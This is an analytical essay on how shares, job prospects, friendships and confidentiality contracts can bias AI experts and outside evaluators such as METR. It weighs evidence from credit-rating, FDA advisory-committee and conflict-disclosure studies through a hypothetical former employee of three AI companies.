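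Someone who hopes to work at a company has a reason to judge it leniently, even if they have no other tie to it. For example, an evaluator on METR's study of Anthropic was reportedly in talks about a job at Anthropic.

The best evidence comes from credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left an agency to work for a company they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with those that other agencies gave the same company at the same time. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but the researchers found no sign that they inflated their ratings of other companies.

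Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) is more favourable to people who change sides. She studied analysts at the rating agency Moody's who rated securities built from pools of loans. Analysts who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than colleagues who rated similar securities at the same time, but not on securities that their future employers had underwritten.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Banks may like to hire accurate analysts, which gives analysts who want those jobs a reason to be accurate, but the prospect of a job with one particular employer still distorts their judgements about that employer. Likewise, an AI evaluator who hopes to work at one AI company may assess most companies carefully but be too kind to that one. The incentive to be accurate is probably weaker in AI, though, because many claims about AI progress never get a test as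 clear as whether a borrower repays or defaults.

### Access, friendship and shared outlook

An evaluator's dependence on free access may affect which tests its staff ask to run, how hard they push for data and how they word a bad result, even if it doesn't change what they believe. Staff who leave no longer depend on that access, but the evaluator still does.

Selling shares does not remove friendships or family ties. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, when he joined a think tank in 2024 to work on AI risk. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether the couple would sell her equity. Karnofsky replied that this would make little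 difference to his conflict of interest, since he could not claim impartiality "when married to the President of a company, equity or no".

Colleagues also influence what a person finds plausible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), shortly before he joined the company to help design Claude's character. He worried that Anthropic might be an echo chamber and described people in general as "quite epistemically permeable". He had already published his main views on AI, so anyone can compare them with what he says later. But he declined to promise that his views would not move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something there that ought to change them.

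If his views do change, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he learned something or picked up his colleagues' outlook, and he may not know himself. The same applies to Ruth if she became more optimistic about automated research while at C. She will still have that optimism when she leaves, though it may fade once she spends her time with other people.

### Who joins and who stays

A company's staff can mostly share a view even if the company never changes anyone's mind. Suppose 500 researchers expect AI to automate AI research within five years and another 500 do not. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second join AI companies, the companies employ 150 believers and 50 doubters, so 75% of their staff are believers. If half the doubters then leave, believers make up 86%.

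These numbers are invented, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, suggested the same mechanism to AFP as a reason why industry leaders and academics disagree. He said that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work for companies that invest heavily in them (Barfield, *Startups and academics clash*, 2025). The same article reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely to produce AGI.

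Selection makes agreement among colleagues at a company weak evidence, because many of them would not be there if they disagreed. They may still be right, and may have joined because they saw early on how powerful the company's methods were.

Anthropic has selected staff for concern about AI as well as confidence in it. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* describes reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. The question may discourage people who care mostly about money, but candidates can easily guess which answer the company wants. Staff selected this way may be more cautious than the rest of the industry but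 still share its belief in fast progress.

Former employees are a selected group too. Those who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and those who leave for a better salary rarely make the news. Interviews with former employees may therefore make staff seem more worried than they are.

### Contracts that silence criticism

A contract can distort what the public hears without affecting anyone's beliefs. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that these terms existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned).

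Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise had been mutual. That July, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained such terms. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

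Terms like these apply after someone has left, and they restrict criticism but not praise. If three of ten former employees praise a company and seven say nothing, a listener who doesn't know about the contracts may assume the seven are content.

Current employees face milder limits. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there, but can write freely about other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledged that informal pressure could still affect what he says.

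### Which way the bias runs

A company can gain from claims that overstate or understate its progress, depending on who is listening. A listener who knows that Ruth holds shares in A may reasonably guess at first that she exaggerates A's progress, but her shares could also give her a reason to understate it.

Claims of fast progress help AI companies raise money. As Barfield pointed out, forecasts of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on computing. Warnings can help them too. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies present the technology as so dangerous that only they can operate it, which makes everyone else dependent on them.

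A company benefits from modest claims about AI progress when higher ones would bring regulation or extra duties. For example, Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, and a company that finds its models below such a threshold avoids the consequences of crossing it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the industry of understatement. He wrote in his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words to sound reasonable in the press but admit their fears in private.

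Kersting and Coxon could both be right about different audiences. Nolan reported that when Anthropic went public, it warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The warning suggests a powerful product, but it also gives the company some protection if investors later complain that they weren't told of the risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) noted that shareholders now press the company for profits. That pressure could make the company reluctant to find a risk that would delay a launch.

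Outsiders and former insiders have interests as well:

| Speaker | Possible gain from claiming fast progress | Possible gain from claiming slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Investors, customers, recruits | Less regulation, fewer duties under its own safety policy |
| Employee who left over safety | Attention, proof that leaving was right | Value of any shares kept, if fears of AI would lead to regulation |
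| Founder of a rival | More money for the whole field | Doubts about competitors' methods |
| Safety organisation | Donations and influence | Better relations with companies that reject the warnings |
| Professional sceptic | Little | Readers, speaking fees, a record of being right |

Yann LeCun's case shows how hard it can be to separate a conviction from a financial interest. While he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which was building large language models, he argued that such models would not lead to human-level AI. He has since founded a company based on a different approach, so he now benefits if investors agree with him. He held this view before he founded the company, which suggests that his financial interest did not create it, though that interest may make the view harder for him to give up.

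Steven Adler has a less obvious interest. He used to research safety at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. His organisation will probably have more influence if people distrust the companies' own assurances. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A listener can't tell from Adler's ties whether those researchers are right.

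### Whether people who assess safety should hold shares

In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith's post about his move, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking equity in the company. The reader argued that if his work might show that further training was unsafe, a basic precaution would be to make sure he did not stand to lose huge sums by saying so.

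An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that it hardly affected their decisions. They had argued within the company for commercially costly measures without noticing any influence from the shares, and expected the money to do a lot of good when donated. The employee admitted to being biased "in a ton of ways", including by friends and a secure, high-status job, but thought the shares accounted for only a tiny part of the bias.

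Others answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and that the evidence about AI risk is so ambiguous that even honourable people could rationalise a convenient answer. The experiments with the lawsuit and the auditors support these critics, because the participants' bias did not depend on their noticing it. The employee conceded that outsiders had good reason to doubt the claim.

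The employee may still be right that friends and colleagues matter more than shares, though nobody in the discussion offered measurements. But this is a weak argument for keeping the shares, since selling them is much easier than replacing friends. Donating the proceeds doesn't fully solve the problem. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, but someone who has promised the money from her shares to a cause she cares about still wants those shares to be worth more.

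Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real, and thought it was most serious for leaders, who have both the most equity and the most influence. He decided to take the equity for now and to reconsider as he learned more about his role. His reasons included donations, but also security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects.

He also pointed out that if safety staff had to refuse equity and received nothing in its place, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and some good researchers would choose that work instead. Paying them the same amount in cash would avoid much of this problem, though they would miss out if the shares rose. He noted that a salary can bias people too, since they may not want to risk losing it by causing trouble.

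Another participant thought that equity could make warnings more persuasive inside the company, because an employee could tell colleagues that she would lose money along with them. The participant thought this would not work outside the company, where many people believe that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

The argument against holding equity is strongest for the few people whose findings could stop a launch. For an engineer with no say in such decisions, equity matters mainly when they speak publicly about AI progress.

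### What giving up shares proves

Some people have left AI companies at a financial cost, and supporters often treat that cost as a reason to believe their warnings. Economists call such an act a costly signal. Someone who did not believe her own warning would leave only if the attention and new opportunities were worth more to her than the money she lost. The more she gave up relative to what she gained, the less likely it is that she is pretending.

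Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his vested equity, which he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI changed its policy a month later, so his refusal no longer threatened his equity. But he could not have known this when he refused, so his decision was still strong evidence of his sincerity.

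Coxon made a real sacrifice by leaving Anthropic, but a smaller one than some headlines suggest. He had been there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before their shares vest, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He therefore gave up shares he would have earned by staying another two months, not shares he already owned. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) says he left before his shares had "fully vested", which could mean that he kept some, but Coxon told Mills that none had vested.

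Coxon also kept his equity in OpenAI, his former employer. At Stanford University in November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked him whether this hurt his credibility. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" and said that he liked money, as NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported. A few days later, he pledged to donate all the proceeds to AI safety organisations, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), but he had not yet named the recipients. The shares gave him little motive for his warnings, since a slowdown in AI would probably make them less valuable. His resignation post had over 115 million views by the next day, though he can't have counted on that much attention.

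Both men's choices are good evidence that they meant what they said, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would do so in future under the pressure to race. His willingness to lose money is evidence for that prediction only to the extent that it shows he had thought hard about it.

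Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had similar fears to Coxon's but stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his public reply to Coxon, in which he agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but was trying its best. The two men disagreed more about what an employee should do than about the danger, and Coxon said at Stanford that he was not sure he had been right to leave.

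Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research and has revised its dates several times. His refusal to sign suggests that he believed each forecast when he made it, but it doesn't help a listener choose between the earlier and later dates.

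## What changes when the ties are to several companies

Most people in the studies of bias had something to gain from one company, such as an auditor's client or a credit analyst's future employer. Ruth owns shares in two competitors, A and B. News that helps A at B's expense raises the value of one holding and lowers the value of the other, so she has little financial reason to favour either in a comparison. But news that AI as a whole is advancing quickly may raise the value of both.

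Her shares can therefore bias her in two ways. A company-specific bias tilts her judgement towards or against one company relative to its rivals. An industry-wide bias tilts her judgement on questions whose answers help or hurt all AI companies together, such as how fast the field is moving. A second tie can offset the company-specific bias from the first, but it may well add to the industry-wide bias.

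### A simple model

A little arithmetic makes the difference easier to see. The model below is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers for AI experts. Let wA be the strength of Ruth's tie to A and wB the strength of her tie to B. Then:

- her bias when she compares A with B is f × (wA − wB);
- her bias about the pace of the whole field is c × (wA + wB).

The numbers f and c measure how strongly her ties affect each kind of judgement. Setting both to 1 keeps the sums simple, though in reality one could be much larger than the other.

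| Ruth's shares | wA | wB | Bias comparing A with B | Bias about the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holding, in A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A full holding in each | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One holding, split equally between them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Ruth owns shares only in A. If she acquires an equally large holding in B, her bias in comparing the two companies disappears, but her bias in forecasting the field's progress doubles. If she instead sells half her shares in A and puts the money into B, the comparison bias still disappears, but the forecasting bias stays the same.

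As with a single tie, the bias about the field can run towards fast or slow progress, depending on who is listening.

In the model, ties add up and opposite pulls cancel exactly. This may be roughly true of shares, but it is less obviously true of friendships, since someone with close friends at both A and B may avoid saying anything that would upset either group. The best evidence on whether several ties cancel out comes from medicine.

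### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Some members have financial ties to the drug's sponsor (the company that wants to sell it), to the sponsor's competitors, or to both. A vote for the drug helps the sponsor and often hurts its competitors, so these votes are a reasonable test of whether the effects of ties to rival companies cancel out.

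Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 1,379 committee members and 15,739 votes between 1997 and 2011. She reported her results as odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of voting "yes" by another's. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio of 1 means that both groups are equally likely to vote yes. The last column of the table converts her ratios into percentages, assuming, for illustration, that the comparison group votes for the sponsor half the time.

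| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison group) | 1 | – | 50% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

The groups fall in the order the model predicts. Members with ties to the sponsor but to none of its competitors favoured the sponsor more than members without ties did. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors were closer to those without ties.

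The result for members with ties to both sides is compatible with no bias, but also with a good deal of bias. Its p-value of 0.48 means that if such ties had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about half the time. These members' odds ratio was 1.16, and a rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.75. That interval includes 1.49, the odds ratio for members with exclusive ties, and by the same rough arithmetic the difference between the two ratios could easily be chance. Pham-Kanter therefore has fairly good evidence that an exclusive tie is associated with voting for the sponsor, but much weaker evidence that a second tie removes the effect.

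A smaller study found no significant link between ties to a drug's sponsor and favourable votes, but it had too little data to rule out a large one. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, looked at 476 votes by the FDA's committee on gastrointestinal drugs, only 33 of which came from members with a tie to the sponsor. The odds ratio for these members was 1.18, with a confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.39, so the result is consistent with a tie nearly halving the odds of a favourable vote or more than doubling them.

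Even if the pattern in Pham-Kanter's data is real, the second tie may not cause it. She gave Relias Media two possible explanations. People with several ties may depend less on any one company, or they may already differ from other advisers, perhaps by having more expertise or scepticism. A scientist whom several companies want to hire is probably good at her job. If such existing differences explain the pattern, giving a biased adviser a second client would not improve his votes.

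Pham-Kanter also pointed out that people who know they are biased might collect more ties to look like the scientists who have several. The more multiple ties reassure listeners, the more reason biased people have to do this. She thought a simple count of ties was a poor guide, and that advisory-board seats and ownership stakes deserved the most suspicion. An AI researcher who owns shares in one company and once gave a paid talk at another has ties to two companies, but the talk does very little to offset the influence of the shares.

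In a later study, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (*Journal of Law and Economics*, 2019), Cooper and Riskind tried two definitions of a conflict on the same kind of FDA committee. Under the FDA's own narrow definition, conflicts were consistently but weakly linked to votes for approval. Under a broader definition, the link was significant and ran the other way, with conflicted members less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as expertise, explained votes better than conflicts did.

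The broad definition may have included more people who work with many companies and know how drug trials go wrong, but that is a guess. The reversal is a good reason not to treat 1.49 and 1.16 as settled facts about what ties do. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies of these committees in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on members' votes.

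The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who speak at the committees' meetings. Speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to give favourable testimony, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. This may be partly because people who already like a drug are more willing to work with its maker. An AI expert who posts a forecast or talks to a journalist is in some ways more like these speakers than like committee members, since she chooses when to speak and nobody has vetted her ties beforehand.

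The FDA vets its advisers, which limits what we can learn about AI from their votes. In the gastrointestinal study, every adviser with a conflict had a waiver from the FDA, and the conflicts were most often worth between $10,000 and $49,999. Someone who joined a leading AI company early may own shares worth hundreds of times as much. Drug advisers also vote on trial results that everyone in the room can see, while much of the evidence about AI progress is secret. These differences suggest that ties could matter more in AI than in these votes.

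### When all the companies gain together

We can learn little about industry-wide bias from votes on drugs, because each vote concerns one company's product. Decisions about what counts as a disease are closer to a forecast about the whole field. If a panel of doctors lowers the threshold for high blood pressure, more people become patients, and every company that sells blood-pressure drugs can gain.

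In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) examined 16 publications in which expert panels changed the definitions of 14 common conditions. Ten of the changes widened a definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. On the 14 panels that disclosed their members' ties, an average of 75% of members had ties to drug or device companies. Members with ties had them to a median of seven companies.

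The panel that created the category "pre-hypertension" in 2003 is the clearest example. Nine of its eleven members had industry ties, to a median of twelve companies. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold drugs for high blood pressure, each had ties to eight of the eleven. A member with so many ties has little reason to prefer Merck to Novartis, but all three companies could benefit from more patients.

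In this situation, the model predicts a large industry-wide bias but no company-specific one. Moynihan and colleagues could not test that prediction because they had no comparison group of panels without ties that had considered similar conditions. Such panels might have widened just as many definitions, since specialists may tend to see more disease whoever pays them, and new evidence can show that people with mild symptoms are at risk. The 2003 panel, for example, cited studies linking blood pressure in the normal range to later illness.

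The exceptions don't show whether industry ties lead to wider definitions either. A panel on anaemia in kidney disease narrowed its definition, even though 15 of its 17 members had ties. The one panel that reported no relevant conflicts, on type 2 diabetes, made a change that Moynihan and colleagues could not classify. They said their data did not support any inference that ties lead to wider definitions, and they did not assess whether the new definitions were medically right.

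They did show that panels can consist mostly of people with a shared interest in one answer, and that such panels may not look closely at the harm that answer could do. None of the publications rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition could do. Panels without ties might have neglected those harms too, so the ties may not explain the omission.

A case from AI provides a small piece of more direct evidence that a shared interest can affect a report. METR and Redwood investigated the incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to Reuters, they said that concern about making companies less willing to bring in outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report. They stood by their findings, and they may have been right to consider future access. But the concern was about AI developers in general, so good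 relations with OpenAI's competitors would not have removed it.

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Because these companies compete with each other, METR has little reason to favour any one of them, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with all five.

### Ruth's comparison and her forecast

Ruth owns shares in both A and B, so saying that A is ahead of B could help one holding and hurt the other. If the two are about equal, her shares give a listener little reason to discount the claim. But she owns nothing in C, her third former employer, so she stands to gain from saying that either A or B is ahead of C. Her friends at C and her hopes of another job there may bias her in C's favour, but nobody can say by how much.

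Investors who believe her forecast that AI will automate AI research within two years may pay more for shares in both companies, so both holdings give her a reason to make it. A journalist might introduce her as someone who "has worked for three rivals and has no axe to grind". This could be fair when she compares A with B, but with the forecast, the journalist would be presenting the main reason to doubt her as a reason to trust her.

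Her knowledge of three companies may still make the forecast better informed, and a listener has to weigh that against the larger financial interest.

The measurement that C's newest model can reproduce published research falls between the two. A good result for C is bad news for A and B as competitors, but it may also suggest that AI in general is improving quickly, which would be good news for them. Ruth herself probably could not say which effect is stronger, but this is the claim that other people can check most easily.

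### Unequal, fading and hostile ties

Equal holdings are a special case. Suppose Ruth owns $900,000 of shares in A and $100,000 in B. Her holdings differ by $800,000, so in the model her comparison bias is 80% of what it would be if she had the whole million in A. Her bias about the field is the same in both cases. Jacob Coxon's position is even more lopsided. He worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic but kept equity only in OpenAI.

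The dollar size of a holding can also be misleading. If A makes only AI models and B is a small part of a company that mostly sells advertising, the value of $100,000 of shares in A depends far more on AI than the value of $100,000 of shares in B's parent company.

When someone holds shares in several AI companies, selling some of them can reduce one bias while increasing another. Suppose Ruth has equal stakes in A and B and sells only her stake in A. Her bias about the field falls from 2 to 1, but her bias in comparing the companies rises from 0 to 1, in B's favour. She is now a better source on the pace of AI but a worse one on which company is ahead. She would have to sell both stakes to remove the financial part of both biases, and any non-financial part would remain.

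Time can do the same thing without any decision on her part. Ruth worked at A first and C last, so her loyalty to A has had the most time to fade, while her friends at C are recent. Listing "A, B and C" as her former employers makes these ties look equal. A listener would learn more from the dates and from what she still owns.

A tie can also be hostile. If Ruth left B after a bitter dispute, the model can represent her tie to B as a negative number. With a tie of 1 to A and −1 to B, her bias in comparing them is 1 − (−1) = 2, twice what it would be if she had never worked at B. Adding the ties gives a bias about the field of 1 + (−1) = 0, which is misleading. Resenting one employer gives her no particular reason to think that AI as a whole is moving slowly, and her shares in A still give her a reason to think it is moving quickly. The estimate of her bias about the field should therefore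 mostly leave out the hostile tie.

Criticism from someone with a hostile tie can still be right, and people who leave on bad terms often know the most about what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the terms made it easy for the company to hide things. They saw the terms as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he had asked colleagues why they were negotiating with outside auditors over access that Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

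A sceptical reader could put the objection down to resentment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) made much the same criticism, but the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses, so its agreement doesn't remove the doubt. OpenAI's own announcement is more useful, because in a footnote the company acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. That admission is inconvenient for OpenAI, so a reader can believe it without having to judge the critics' motives.

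### Secrets owed to several companies

Someone who has worked at several companies usually has to keep each one's secrets, and this most restricts the comparisons that she is unusually well placed to make. If Ruth wants to say that A's unreleased model is better than B's, she may be revealing secrets of both. Either company can refuse permission, and the one that is behind has an obvious reason to.

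METR works with several competing AI companies, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) bars staff from commenting on companies based on non-public information. Staff may report specific results, such as one company's model doing better than another's on METR's tasks. But outside official communications, the policy asks them to avoid sweeping remarks such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task".

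The rule exists because somebody who has tested every leading company's unreleased models reveals a little about each when she says that none of them can do something. Yet this kind of remark would also help a government most. Under the policy, an evaluator's casual opinion about the state of the field should rest on public information alone, so it may be worth no more than a well-read outsider's.

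METR also warns its staff about making forecasts on public prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. This is sensible, because a sudden bet by someone at METR could reveal an unannounced model. But it makes it harder for people with knowledge of several companies to build a public record of scored forecasts on the questions they know most about, so listeners may have no record to use in checking their calibration.

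Secrecy can also stop people in the same organisation from sharing what they know. At METR, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename even among colleagues. So METR can have tested models from several companies even if few of its staff have seen unreleased models from more than one.

### The proposal to stop evaluators working at two companies at once

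In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that embedded evaluators could carry one company's secrets to another. One unnamed person familiar with the talks said the measures under discussion included preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The drawbacks of such a ban depend on whether it would apply to people or to whole organisations. A ban on individuals would resemble what METR already does when it restricts sensitive projects to the staff who need to see them. A ban on organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Later events suggest that the companies did not insist on a ban on organisations, at least for METR. Six of its staff were working inside Anthropic in mid-October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and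 on 16 November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR too.

A ban on organisations would put at risk work like METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and a public one once the companies had approved what it could disclose.

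If four evaluators had each examined one company and one company's progress looked faster, readers would not know whether the company or the evaluator's method explained the difference, even if all four reports were good. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much the method can affect a result.

An evaluator could still visit the companies one after another, since the proposal concerned simultaneous work. In a slower field, this would be nearly as good as assessing them all at once. But if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a company assessed three months after its rival would seem able to handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, even if the two were level. Evaluators could correct for this if they knew each company's rate of progress, but that is often what they are trying to find out.

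A ban could also make evaluators more dependent. An evaluator that works at both A and B can lose access to A and still have work. If it works only at A, it has an exclusive tie, and exclusive ties were associated with favourable votes in Pham-Kanter's data. The comparison is loose because her committee members had money at stake, whereas METR would risk losing access.

The companies' worry is still reasonable. An evaluator who has just seen why a training method works at A will still know it at B, and even an innocent question could give B a useful hint. Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's November assessment that such details could help rivals go faster, so a leak could speed up the whole field as well as cost Anthropic money. But evaluators already lack access to some of the most valuable secrets. Even METR's staff at Anthropic cannot see the architecture of the company's models.

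Separate teams could preserve part of the benefit. One team would work at A and another at B, using the same tests and definitions, and a third group would see only the results. This should work well for anything the teams can agree to measure in advance. It would work less well for the kind of thing Ruth noticed only because she had been at both companies, such as a method that failed at A because A's engineers had set it up badly. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Someone who had seen similar evidence at another company might rule some of them out, but a colleague who receives only a table of results probably could not.

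## What disclosing ties does to speakers and listeners

Ruth could sell her shares in A and B, but she can't undo the years she spent at three AI companies. METR needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models. When people can't or won't give up a tie, the usual remedy is to tell the audience about it. Disclosure is easy and hardly anyone objects to it, but experiments suggest it helps less than people expect and sometimes makes advice worse.

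### What a useful disclosure contains

Suppose a newspaper prints Ruth's forecast that AI will automate AI research within two years, with this note underneath:

> Ruth Hallam has worked with several leading AI companies and advises an AI evaluation organisation.

The note is true, but most readers would probably take it as a list of qualifications. A better one would be much longer:

> Ruth Hallam worked at A from 2016 to 2019, at B from 2019 to 2022 and at C from 2022 to March 2026. She owns shares in A and B worth about $400,000 each, together roughly half her savings, and none in C. She has close friends at C and may apply for a job there again. She is a paid adviser to an evaluator that receives free access to models from A and C. Her contracts forbid her to discuss unreleased models or abandoned projects at any of the three companies. No company commissioned this article or saw it before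 publication.

The second note gives the companies, the kind of each tie, its size and dates, and whether it continues. It also covers what Ruth may not say and who controlled the work. If the article appears in November 2026, readers can use the longer note to answer several questions that the shorter one leaves open:

| Question | Answer from the longer note |
|---|---|
| Does she gain if people think A is ahead of B? | Hardly, because her holdings are about equal |
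| Does she gain if AI as a whole seems to be moving fast? | Probably, through both holdings |
| How old is her inside knowledge? | Eight months for C, about four years for B and seven for A |
| Could she know of evidence against her forecast that she can't mention? | Yes, especially from abandoned projects |
| Did a company edit the article? | No |

The share of a speaker's savings tied up in a company matters as much as the dollar amount. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that his OpenAI equity made up 85% of his family's net worth, and listeners can judge the pressure on him better from that share than from the sum alone.

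Few newspapers would print a note that long under a two-line quotation. If there is room for only one fact, it should be the continuing tie that bears most directly on the claim. For the forecast, that would be "she owns shares in two AI companies".

### How disclosure can make advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes the best-known experiment on disclosure, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Students were divided into advisers and listeners, and the listeners had to guess the value of jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners read an adviser's suggestion and saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away before guessing, and they earned more for accurate guesses.

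In one group, advisers also earned more when the listener's guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the listener guessed too high. Listeners in only one of those two groups saw a note, in bold type, disclosing this. The 147 students went through six jars, worth $18.16 on average.

| | Average advice | Average guess | Average size of listeners' errors | Listeners' pay per round |
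|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| Conflict hidden | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| Conflict disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

The advisers also wrote down what they privately thought each jar was worth. Their advice exceeded these estimates by an average of $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 when it was disclosed. Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but listeners discounted it by only about $2.50 more, so they made larger errors than listeners who had received no warning.

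The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but by luck. Most people undervalued the coins, so inflated advice raised the average towards the true value even as individual guesses became less accurate. For the same reason, listeners whose advisers had no conflict did hardly better than those whose advisers hid one.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, followed this up with a more realistic task. According to Cain's dissertation, 261 people took part, and listeners guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it, in their own handwriting, suggested $255,000. This time listeners discounted the advice significantly, which tended to improve their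 guesses, but they still earned less than listeners whose advisers did not disclose the conflict.

The researchers propose two explanations. An adviser who expects listeners to discount her advice may exaggerate to make up for it. She may also feel freer to mislead people once she has warned them, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. In a follow-up experiment, participants did judge it less unethical to mislead someone after a disclosure. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration was more mixed, because some advisers toned down their advice so that listeners would not dismiss it.

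Unlike these advisers, who were anonymous and knew that they were inflating their numbers, Ruth has a reputation and probably believes her forecast. But Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse. They thought mandatory disclosure might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition probably disciplines AI forecasters less, since their audience may have to wait years to find out who was right.

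Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it clearer than it would be in real life that the adviser is lying. A reader who learns about Ruth's shares can't tell from them whether she is lying.

### When speakers can turn the conflict down

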